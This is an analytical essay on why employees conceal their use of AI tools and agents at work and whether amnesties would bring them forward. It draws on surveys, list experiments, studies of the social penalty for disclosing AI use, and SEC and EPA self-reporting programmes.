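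The 57% also counts everyone who chose any answer other than "never", including "rarely". About 40% answered "sometimes" or more often to each of the two questions. The 57% also covers only people who use AI. Since 27% of employees said they never use it at work, about 42% of all employees had ever concealed AI use, though some respondents probably didn't admit concealing their use even in an anonymous survey.

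Figures change further as others repeat them. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn for the claim that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers. In that report, 53% is the share of AI users who worry that using AI for important tasks makes them look replaceable, and 52% is the share who are reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. That reluctance is much narrower than hiding AI use altogether. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI assistants to employers.

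Gillespie and colleagues also found that people whose organization had rules on generative AI were more likely to have put sensitive company information into public AI tools. The share was 67% where the organization banned generative AI, 56% where it had a policy guiding its use, 38% where employees didn't know if there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The researchers conclude that bans may not work. They may be right, but companies are also more likely to introduce a ban after discovering a leak, and they have more reason to write a policy if their staff use AI heavily. The 67% figure also comes from the smallest group, since only 6% of employees reported a ban.

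The survey's main weakness for an organization trying to find agents is that it had no question about them. Its list of tools includes chatbots, voice assistants, image generators and robots. The closest entry, which 18% of respondents chose, combines workflow automation with predictive analytics. The analyst who connected an approved product to the customer database without telling anyone could truthfully report using a tool from their employer, putting nothing into a public tool and never passing off AI's work as their own, all without revealing the agent.

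The survey is also almost two years old. It gives a reasonable idea of how willing people were to conceal ordinary AI use in early 2025, but a company can't estimate its number of undeclared agents by multiplying the 57% by its headcount. Senior managers' impressions are no substitute, because executives significantly underestimated how much their staff used AI, according to a 2025 McKinsey analysis cited by Xia and colleagues.

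### Disclosing only when asked

Interviews give a better idea of why people say nothing. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Two of the five researchers work for IBM, which sells AI products. The freelancers described several habits:

| Habit | Number of the 41 |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 16 |
| Disclose, but stress that AI only helped | 9 |
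| Decide case by case | 8 |
| Disclose up front | 5 |
| Never disclose | 3 |

Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought raising the subject would be unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing with a boss which software to use for email. Many also assumed the client already knew. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed clients could usually recognize AI's work, and one took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, and rated their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. An employee could make the same mistake by assuming the security team has seen the agent on the network and doesn't mind.

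About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. This gives employers a reason to ask each person directly instead of announcing an amnesty and waiting. An announcement would miss the largest group in the interviews, who would disclose if asked. Only three of the 41 interviewees said they would never disclose. However, these answers are self-reported, and telling a client carries different risks from telling an employer's security team.

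Asking also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Freelancers who disclosed only on request usually gave a general answer, such as that AI had helped with a draft. The analyst could say "I use AI for some of my emails" and leave out that the agent sends them unreviewed. An employer would have to ask what the tool can access and whether it acts on its own.

Some freelancers did reason much as the economic models suggest. They knew a client might end a contract or demand a refund, but thought they were unlikely to meet one who objected that strongly. The gain from working faster was large and certain. One freelancer said it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission, a phrase that became the paper's title.

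### What rules do to disclosure

Hwang and colleagues then showed the clients' own AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what they would do under each. The more a policy encouraged AI, the more willing they were to disclose using it. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers to tell them about any violation, but freelancers often saw a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule. In terms of the economic model, a ban gives freelancers more to lose by disclosing the uses that the client most wants to know about.

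Most clients who allowed AI for limited tasks thought disclosure was unnecessary, while about half of the freelancers thought they had to disclose AI use without being asked. An employer that approves a wide range of agents might therefore face the milder problem of receiving many reports about harmless ones. This is another reason to tell staff which agents it wants to hear about.

The freelancers generally meant to follow the policies but often misread them. Some policies required them to use common sense or avoid "sensitive topics" without defining either. Others allowed AI for "minor tasks", which freelancers thought included drafting emails, but clients considered that major if the email went to a customer. The insurance analyst and the insurer could disagree in the same way about an agent that answers routine claims. Freelancers who had worked under explicit AI policies before interpreted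 new ones more accurately, so clear rules may have some lasting value.

Freelancers have no IT department and can lose a client over a single job, so their answers may not match those of employees. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 office workers between December 2024 and January 2025, including a solicitor, an accountant and several software engineers. All used generative AI at least weekly. The researchers excluded people whose employers banned it, so the interviews show why people conceal AI use even where it isn't banned. One of the five researchers works for Microsoft.

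Some people hid their AI use because of stigma. A trainee solicitor avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues, who would have asked why she didn't look things up in books. Others hid it out of professional pride. A university lecturer used guidelines meant for catching students to remove words such as "delves" and "leverage" from his own text, and thought that really clever users leave no trace. Earlier studies had attributed concealment to shame or a wish for status, but Xia and colleagues found that some people also treat successful concealment as evidence of expertise.

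Another participant fixed a colleague's spreadsheet with AI's help and didn't mention the AI. She thought he was a genius, and he expected her and others to keep bringing him their problems. Disclosing would have meant giving up a reputation that AI had helped him earn. In the formula for the downside of disclosing, the loss of standing is therefore larger than embarrassment alone. Experiments on how people judge those who admit to using AI give some indication of how large it might be.

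Some people kept quiet for reasons unrelated to reputation. A cybersecurity engineer would not admit that she used AI every day while her company's policies were still in draft, although she believed everyone at the company used it. A software engineer said nobody cared how the work got done. A professor of digital business thought AI was no more worth mentioning than Google or Excel. The cybersecurity engineer might speak up if the company promised not to punish anyone before the policy was final, while the professor would need to hear why an agent with mailbox access is different from a spreadsheet.

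A sample of nineteen people is too small to show how common any of these reasons is, and the interviewees talked mostly about drafting text and code. Hiding an agent may also differ from hiding a chatbot. Editing out a chatbot's typical words hides its use from a reader, but doesn't remove the traces an agent leaves in a mailbox or on a company laptop.

### Asking about other people

People shade their survey answers to look better, a tendency called social desirability bias. One way around it is to ask what other people do, since someone who won't admit to using AI may say that their friends use it. If people answered honestly and knew what their peers did, the rates they reported for themselves and for their peers should match on average, because everyone in the group is also somebody else's peer.

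Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and their peers', and presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that about 60% of students said they used AI, compared with 90% when the question was about their peers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says students typically estimated that others used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero or one.

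The researchers then showed the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most pointed to shame and to the fear of seeming unable to do the work. These answers are weaker evidence than they may look, because they are opinions about why other people might lie. Imas concludes the true figure is close to 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on laptops in class, but acknowledges that nobody has checked what students do on their computers.

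Students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report explains that AI use is easy to notice on campus, so a minority can seem like everyone. Students have made the same mistake about drinking, drugs and casual sex. More than 25 years ago, some colleges began telling students that most of them drank in moderation, and some public health officials say that heavy drinking then fell. If an employer announcing an amnesty tells staff that hidden agents are widespread, they may be less ashamed to admit to one, but the message may also persuade others to set one up.

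The wording could also explain part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students said that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student uses it, and a fully informed and honest group would all say so. That would produce a 40-point gap without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. The question about days per week doesn't have this flaw and also produced a large gap, so the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

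When researchers asked students at a liberal arts college for a percentage instead, the gap between students' own reported use and their estimates of peers' use almost disappeared. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The two questions differ, since the second could include use outside schoolwork, and the college may attach less shame to AI. But the result shows that a 30-point correction from Chicago can't simply be added to every other survey.

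Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 6,000 students surveyed at seven British universities said they didn't use AI for their studies. The article cites this as evidence against the belief that all students use AI. As one reader pointed out in the comments, that reasoning is circular if the worry is that students lie about their use.

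Employees may instead exaggerate their AI use when their company encourages it, Imas told Chicago Booth Review. Staff at such a company could overstate their AI use in general because they are proud of using the chatbot, yet not mention an agent that reads customer records because they are nervous about it. Questions about AI use as a whole would then give a poor picture of both chatbot and agent use.

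### Hiding an answer in a count

A list experiment lets people answer truthfully without revealing their answer. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

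Indirect methods have found more AI cheating than students admit to when asked directly. One study, described in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, found nearly three times the rate that direct questions did. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used an indirect method in a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities, and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov told Kapoor that the figure was conservative, since students still had to recognize that what they did wasn't allowed. Likewise, an employee who has never heard of the rule on agents can't report breaking it, however the question is asked.

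*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. A list experiment, for example, might make an employee who had never thought of hiding their use of an agent wonder why the company is being so careful. List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation to the counts.

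Even so, it could help with the hardest part of measuring coverage, which is estimating how many agents are missing from the register. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees gives half of them a list of harmless statements. The other half get the same list plus "I use an AI agent for work that is not on the company's register", with a short explanation of what counts as an agent. The first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.9. The difference of 0.3 suggests that 30% of staff, or about 600 people, have an undeclared agent.

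If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way, compared with 2 for a direct question to the same number of people. So the true figure is probably between about 420 and 780. If another 60 employees have agents and have registered all of them, the register covers about 9% of the people who use agents, and probably between 7% and 12%. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the register misses most of the people who use agents. It counts people rather than agents, and one person may run several. It also misses anyone who doesn't realize that what they built is an agent, and it doesn't show which employees to ask.

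## What experiments show about the cost of admitting AI use

Employees who hide their AI use often say they expect others to think less of them. Interviews can't show whether they are right, because nobody sees the same person judged both with and without disclosing. In an experiment, researchers can show two groups the same work, tell only one group that AI helped, and compare the ratings. The difference roughly measures the standing an employee loses by disclosing, which the economic models include but can't quantify.

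### What people expect and what colleagues think

In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked 180 chatbot users whether they had ever kept their use secret, and 112 said they had. The researchers collected 125 usable cases, from work tasks and schoolwork to personal messages. People hid their use mainly because of how they viewed it themselves or how they thought others would view it.

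The researchers then asked 300 users whether they would disclose using AI for different tasks. For looking up general information, 40% would not volunteer that they had used AI, and 16% would hide it even if somebody asked. For five other kinds of task, including work tasks and creative writing, the figures were 72% and 54%. The task mattered mainly because it changed how harshly people expected others to judge them. In the interviews with freelancers, by contrast, only three of 41 said they would never disclose. Asking employees directly may therefore get fewer honest answers than those interviews suggest, at least where people expect a harsh judgment.

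Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether such expectations are right in four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

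The fear is therefore broadly justified, at least for first impressions of strangers. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, although everyone reviewed the same code. Unlike Reif and colleagues, they found a larger penalty for women and older workers.

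Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI features, ran a similar test in spring 2026 with 961 American office workers. They all rated the same email summarizing a business proposal, from the same fictional colleague, but only some saw a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian's headline result is that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but a multiple like that can come from a very small starting figure, so the 24-point difference is more useful.

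When managers know that an analyst used AI, they seem to discount the analyst's effort more than the quality of the work. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025), 92 managers at a consulting firm rated research briefs on a seven-point scale. Two junior analysts had written each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT. Managers who didn't know which version involved ChatGPT rated the revised one 0.39 points higher. Managers who did know rated it 0.17 points higher, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Knowing about the AI use changed their estimates of the work involved much more. They thought the ChatGPT version had taken about a quarter less time than the other, when it had taken longer. A manager who learns of the insurance analyst's agent might likewise conclude that the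 analyst has time to spare.

### When the judgment costs money

People can give a harsh rating for free, and they may be less harsh when they have to pay. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) charged people for being harsh. One set of participants earned a £1 bonus for counting emojis correctly in five pictures, and most of them could press a button to see an AI's answer. Then 491 people, broadly representative of the UK, received 40p each and could spend some of it to destroy another person's bonus, with no gain to themselves.

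| Pictures solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was visible | Bonus destroyed when the user reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who could not have used AI also lost about 10%, so some participants liked destroying money regardless of AI use. Heavy AI users, however, lost more than three times as much. People lost slightly less when they reported heavy use than when others observed it, but slightly more when they reported no use than when others could see that they had used none. Participants apparently doubted some of those who denied using AI.

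Yang and colleagues found much stronger suspicion. Of the managers told that analysts had written a brief without ChatGPT, 44% still believed the analysts had used it. Among managers told nothing, about three-quarters suspected AI in both versions. Employees who say nothing about AI may therefore already be suspected of using it, and a company that asks everyone to declare their agents should expect some managers to doubt those who declare none.

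*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested what people do when their next job depends on someone who can see how much they use AI. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories for $10. After giving a first answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. A human resources specialist would then score them, and 30% would get a second job at double the pay. A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI.

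Workers switched to the AI's suggestion on 30.5% of the pictures when this was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right, and they were no choosier about the AI's suggestions. Almog reproduced almost the same loss of accuracy by randomly cancelling some of the private group's switches. The visible group gave up some accuracy to look less dependent on AI, even though accuracy was supposed to win them the second job.

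Almog then had 93 rehired workers score other workers' profiles. Their bonus depended partly on how well their eventual partner did. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and each percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's model, a worker should accept the AI's suggestion whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy of 85%. If the evaluator scores like these 93 people, switching raises the worker's expected score only when that confidence is below 49% (85 minus 36). Some of the penalty may reflect sound inference, since of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right unaided. The scorers were also peers, and a human resources specialist may judge workers differently.

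These workers could reduce their AI use but couldn't hide it. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* describes three studies, with 1,678 applicants for a small paid job and 477 evaluators, in which applicants could hide their AI use. Compulsory disclosure greatly reduced visible AI use, but some applicants responded by using AI in ways that avoided both disclosure and detection. Human resources professionals who didn't know AI had helped gave these applications the highest ratings. As applicants learned that using AI improved their work but drew disapproval, nearly twice as many chose to hide it.

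The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* includes an anecdote from Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas. Prommer says engineers there stopped using AI when they had to credit it for its part in their work. Some of them may instead have kept using it without disclosing it.

### Owning up and being found out

The 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) compared people who disclosed AI use with people who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to a University of Arizona news release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

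Schilke and Reimann explain the drop in trust by a loss of legitimacy, the sense that somebody is doing a job the way it ought to be done. People still expect a human to do certain work, and disclosure draws attention to the fact that one didn't. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew AI was involved. An employer therefore can't protect its staff's reputations just by making everyone disclose.

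Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on the chance of being found out. If that chance is one in ten, an employee who cares only about reputation gains by coming forward only if exposure does more than ten times as much damage as disclosure. At three in ten, the threshold is a little over three times as much. This is another reason for a company to tell staff that it is searching for agents.

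### What an amnesty leaves in place

An amnesty removes the formal penalty, but colleagues may still think less of the person who comes forward. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers stigmatize colleagues who work with AI and help them less.

In the earlier worked example, with a full amnesty, a 30% chance of detection and an even chance of losing a disclosed agent, the employee comes forward only if the loss of standing is worth less than ten days' pay. If being caught damages their standing twice as much as disclosing does, the limit rises to 17.5 days' pay. The experiments measure trust and ratings, so they don't show whether real employees' losses are above or below that limit. But an ambitious employee could easily value a 24-point better chance of being recommended for a good project at more than ten days' pay.

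A company that offers forgiveness for unauthorized AI use may also do harm, because it tells everyone that the people who accept have broken a rule. An entry in a register that all agent users have to fill in still shows who uses an agent, but it doesn't imply that they broke a rule.

### What might lower the cost

Careful wording slightly reduces the penalty for admitting AI use. Atlassian found that 51% of evaluators would recommend colleagues who said AI had helped them support the team and the client, compared with 43% for colleagues who said it had saved them time. Both groups did worse than colleagues who never mentioned AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even with softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output.

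Open norms look more promising. Atlassian found that among participants who said their team celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared and people rated AI users as more efficient. However, Atlassian asked participants about their teams' norms instead of randomly assigning participants to different norms. People who like AI may seek out such teams, and they would probably judge AI users kindly on any team. Atlassian also has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI tools to teams.

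Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, assigned norms at random. Participants imagined being a new consultant who sees that others usually ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. The consultant then picks one of the two, and the client dislikes the resulting report. Choosing AI generally led to more regret, but the difference was smaller when others usually used AI. So a norm can change how people feel about their own choice, though the experiment didn't test whether they would disclose it or how colleagues would react.

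Norms about disclosing AI use already vary. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 12% of nearly 1,000 respondents wanted colleagues to say both that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. Another 5% rejected any special duty to disclose or reversed it, some because they thought the real lapse was not using AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so younger people won't necessarily be more accepting of AI use.

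A department head could try to set a norm by being the first to register an agent, but there is little direct evidence that this works. Kornowicz and colleagues expected a superior's example to affect regret more than a coworker's, but found no significant difference. The department head would also risk losing trust, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduces trust in supervisors too. Research on error reporting in hospital teams is more informative about what leaders can do.

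It is less clear whether disclosing to someone who uses AI helps. In the third experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acting as managers chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and the managers' pay depended on the chosen candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. Niszczota and Grützner likewise found that regular users judged heavy AI use less harshly. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who often used AI, and the 93 evaluators in Almog's experiment had all worked with the AI themselves. A security analyst who builds agents may well react more kindly to a disclosure, but an employer shouldn't rely on that.

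The penalty for admitting AI use may depend on the task as much as on who hears the admission. In their fourth experiment, Reif and colleagues had 1,006 people assess candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, and people saw AI users as slightly better suited to it. Employees may therefore find it easier to admit using an agent that sorts routine email than one that decides whether a claim is valid.

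The remaining remedy is to let employees disclose in confidence to somebody who doesn't rate their work. Two findings support it indirectly. Workers in Almog's experiment used AI more when the person scoring them couldn't see it, and the people Zhang and colleagues studied hid their use mainly because they feared others' judgment. But in a companion experiment by Almog, people cut back on AI when observed, even if the observer's opinion had no effect on their pay. Confidentiality would therefore probably reduce employees' reluctance to admit AI use, but not eliminate it.

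Sharing responsibility might also make disclosure easier, because when a team discloses AI use, outsiders don't know which member used it. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) tests this by comparing economics papers by the same economist with different numbers of coauthors. It finds no detectable change in how often the papers disclose AI use. The evidence is weak because the disclosure data came from only about four effective sources.

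Disclosure is also hard to keep confidential in practice, because the person who decides whether the insurance analyst's agent may keep answering claims is often the analyst's manager. If the analyst tells the security team in confidence and the manager later finds the agent on a list, the analyst may suffer what Schilke and Reimann found to be the worst outcome, exposure by a third party. It would be fairer to tell employees before they disclose exactly what their manager will learn, and to let them tell the manager themselves.

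### From help with a task to an agent

In nearly all of these experiments, AI helped somebody write, count or classify something, whereas the insurance analyst's agent reads customers' letters and sends replies with the analyst's login. Colleagues might care more about what the agent has done with the data than about whether the analyst is lazy, and none of these ratings measure that concern. Niszczota and Grützner found that the penalty grew with the amount of AI use, so it could be larger for an agent, which does more of the work. But building an agent takes some skill, which colleagues might admire.

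Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, highlights a passage in which Schilke and Reimann write that people trust somebody who discloses AI use even less than an autonomous AI agent doing the same task. If so, the analyst could lose more trust by saying "my agent answered this" than the company would by openly letting an approved agent answer claims.

Few of the experiments involved breaking a rule. If people object to AI use because it seems illegitimate, they will probably object more when it was also forbidden. Official approval might then repair some of the damage, but nobody has tested this. Most participants also judged strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone known for hard work. Almog's results give some reason to doubt this. In one version of the experiment, workers knew that the specialist had heard about their strong track records,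 and they avoided the AI just as much. Some said the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

No experiment published in 2026 or earlier appears to have varied immunity, anonymity or audit risk and measured whether people disclose their AI tools. The studies in *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* come closest, but they examine a requirement to disclose rather than a promise of leniency. The case for an AI amnesty therefore rests on theory and evidence from other fields.

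One trial that does concern agents, *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), was registered in July 2026 and is now under way at a large consulting firm. The firm has invited about 5,000 employees to create agents trained on their own knowledge. It offers a random half of its roughly 300 teams credit for doing so, through recognition, better promotion prospects and rights they keep if they leave. The main outcome is whether employees sign up, and the researchers also ask who should have access to the agent. The results will show whether credit persuades people to build agents openly, but not whether it persuades them to reveal agents they are already hiding.

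## What happened when regulators rewarded self-reporting

For decades, regulators have offered lower penalties to companies and taxpayers who report their own violations, usually while also searching for those who don't. Their records show what people did when real money was at stake, which experiments on AI use rarely do. But no regulator chose at random whom to inspect or treat leniently, so it is harder to tell what made people come forward.

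### Unapproved messaging at financial firms

The closest match to undeclared AI agents comes from American finance. Brokers and investment advisers must keep records of their business communications, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can demand when it investigates wrongdoing. At many firms, employees, including supervisors and senior managers, discussed business by text message or chat app on their own phones, and the firms kept no copies. The SEC calls these messages "off-channel communications". Like the insurance analyst, these employees were using a convenient tool that their employer hadn't approved and couldn't see.

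The SEC announced its first cases in 2021 and then pursued one group of firms after another. By August 2024 it had settled with more than 60 brokers, according to Mondaq's *Latest Round of SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements Highlights Risks for Investment Advisers*. The SEC reviewed only a sample of employees and messages. National Law Review's *What Private Equity Firms Need to Know About the Ongoing SEC Investigation* lists the factors the SEC considered when setting a penalty: the firm's size, how many people and messages were involved, what the firm had done to prevent such messages, earlier settlements, and whether the firm had reported itself and cooperated.

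Chapman and Cutler's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions of Note* (2024) puts the penalties at more than $2 billion over three years, including those from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year-End Update* (2025) attributes $600 million of the SEC's 2024 total to these cases.

Firms that reported themselves generally paid less. In August 2024, 26 firms settled with the SEC for $400,000 to $50 million each. The three that had reported themselves paid $1.6 million to $5.5 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*. In September, the SEC settled with 12 more firms, some of them jointly. The penalties below come from the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024).

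| Firm | Credited with reporting itself | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stifel, Nicolaus | No | $35 million |
| Invesco (two companies) | No | $35 million |
| CIBC (two companies) | No | $12 million |
| Glazer Capital | No | $2 million |
| Intesa Sanpaolo IMI Securities | No | $1.5 million |
| Canaccord Genuity | Yes | $1.25 million |
| Regions Securities | Yes | $750,000 |
| Alpaca Securities | No | $400,000 |
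| Focused Wealth Management | No | $325,000 |
| Qatalyst Partners | Yes | Nothing |

The three self-reporting firms paid about $0.7 million on average, while the other seven settlements averaged about $12 million. This gap exaggerates the discount for self-reporting, because the SEC charges bigger firms more and the biggest penalties went to big firms. Alpaca and Focused Wealth got no credit for self-reporting but still paid less than Canaccord and Regions, which did. The SEC says Canaccord and Regions would have paid significantly more if they hadn't self-reported, but outsiders can't verify this.

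Qatalyst, an investment bank, searched for off-channel messages because the SEC had punished other firms for them. It found that people at various levels, including senior leaders, had sent such messages and continued to do so after the first cases became public. It disciplined the staff involved and reported its findings. The SEC waived the penalty, citing the bank's report, its cooperation and its efforts to comply.

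A day earlier, the SEC had also charged but not fined Atom Investors, an investment adviser that had reported itself. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the SEC gave no reason for not fining it. Atom had helped with an investigation of another party, and that help may have mattered more than its self-report. The two firms were the first to avoid a fine by reporting themselves, according to Compliance Week's *Regs levy $120M in fines over off-channel comms*.

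The August and September settlements covered 39 firms, including Atom, and the SEC credited only seven with reporting themselves. The other 32 had kept quiet through almost three years of well-publicized fines. Most made that choice before any firm had escaped a fine, when confessing could earn at best a discount of unknown size. Chapman and Cutler warned that even a firm with a robust compliance programme could face charges for what the programme found, which gives firms a reason not to look for problems. The settlements also can't show how many other firms had the same problem without the SEC finding out.

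The SEC's leadership has changed since then, and the agency treated past settlements as a guide rather than as binding. A firm that discovers off-channel messages in 2026 can cite Qatalyst, but it can't count on the same treatment.

### Polluters who report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a more predictable offer in its 1995 Audit Policy, under which a company that reports its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists the nine conditions. Among other things, the company must find the violation through its own checks, disclose it within 21 days of finding it and before the EPA announces an inspection, and normally fix it within 60 days. The offer doesn't cover repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

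A company that meets every condition pays no punitive penalty, and one that found the problem by chance instead of through systematic checks gets 75% off that penalty. Either way, the company has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. A factory that skipped months of required sampling, for example, owes the cost of the sampling. Otherwise, a company could profit by violating first and confessing later.

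The deadline is worth copying because it runs from the day the company discovers the violation. An old violation can still qualify, and a company that has just found one has a reason to report it quickly. An employer could give staff three weeks to report, starting the day they learn that something they built counts as an agent.

Few companies took up the offer. Stafford examined about 631,000 facilities that came under hazardous waste rules and found that 325 of them, or about one in 1,900, had disclosed an environmental violation in 2001. Regulators inspected only 3% of the facilities that year but found violations at roughly 6,000, which was about 1% of all the facilities and nearly 20 times the number that had come forward. The scarcity of inspections may explain why so few disclosed. Almost nine in ten facilities had gone five years without one, and Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts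 that people who don't expect a search will stay silent however large the penalty discount.

### Whether inspections make companies confess

Several studies have tested that prediction by examining which facilities use the Audit Policy. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), as summarized in their *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for a campaign. Facilities that had been promised immunity were also more likely to report. Stafford found more disclosure among frequently inspected facilities, and found that state immunity laws significantly affected disclosure.

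In some of those campaigns, the EPA offered leniency before it looked for violations, the order that Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports. For example, it wrote to small steel mills that they had a "unique opportunity" to correct any violations before it and the states increased inspections.

The weakness of these studies is that inspectors go where they expect trouble. A plant with many violations attracts more inspections and also has more violations to disclose, so inspections and disclosures would rise together even if inspections had no effect on managers. The researchers could allow for a plant's past record but not for violations that nobody had found.

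*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators caught breaking environmental law in the same period, and finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. But regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the comparison group had probably been inspected unusually often, which could hide a real effect. In another study, Stretesky and Gabriel made the same kind of comparison but measured inspections across whole industries and regions, and found more self-reporting where inspections were common.

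On balance, the evidence suggests that a visible search prompts disclosure, though it doesn't show how large the effect is. Qatalyst searched its own records after seeing what had happened to others, which is consistent with that effect.

### What companies confess to

Companies report different kinds of violations from those that inspectors find. Pfaff and Sanchirico reviewed every case filed under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999. According to Stafford, they found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and speculated that some companies were confessing to minor violations to distract regulators from other problems.

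They may be right about some companies, but the terms of the offer would produce the same pattern among honest ones. The EPA excludes violations that did serious harm. It also makes companies repay what they saved by not complying, which is far more for a missing filter than for a missing form. An employer that excludes "reckless" or "high-risk" agents from its amnesty should expect a similar result, with many disclosures of calendar assistants and few of agents that approve payments.

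Besides a lower penalty, self-reporting can also bring a company less scrutiny. Stafford models regulators who sort facilities into a group they watch closely and a group they mostly leave alone. A facility goes into the closely watched group when an inspector finds a violation, and disclosing a violation gives it a chance to get out. A company with a facility in that group might confess to something small just to be watched less closely.

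She tested whether disclosure led to fewer inspections the following year. Because inspections and disclosure affect each other, she used state immunity laws to isolate the effect of disclosure. These laws make disclosure less risky but give inspectors no obvious reason to visit or stay away. Facilities that disclosed in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002. The result is based on only 325 disclosures and assumes that states with immunity laws don't also differ in how they choose which facilities to inspect.

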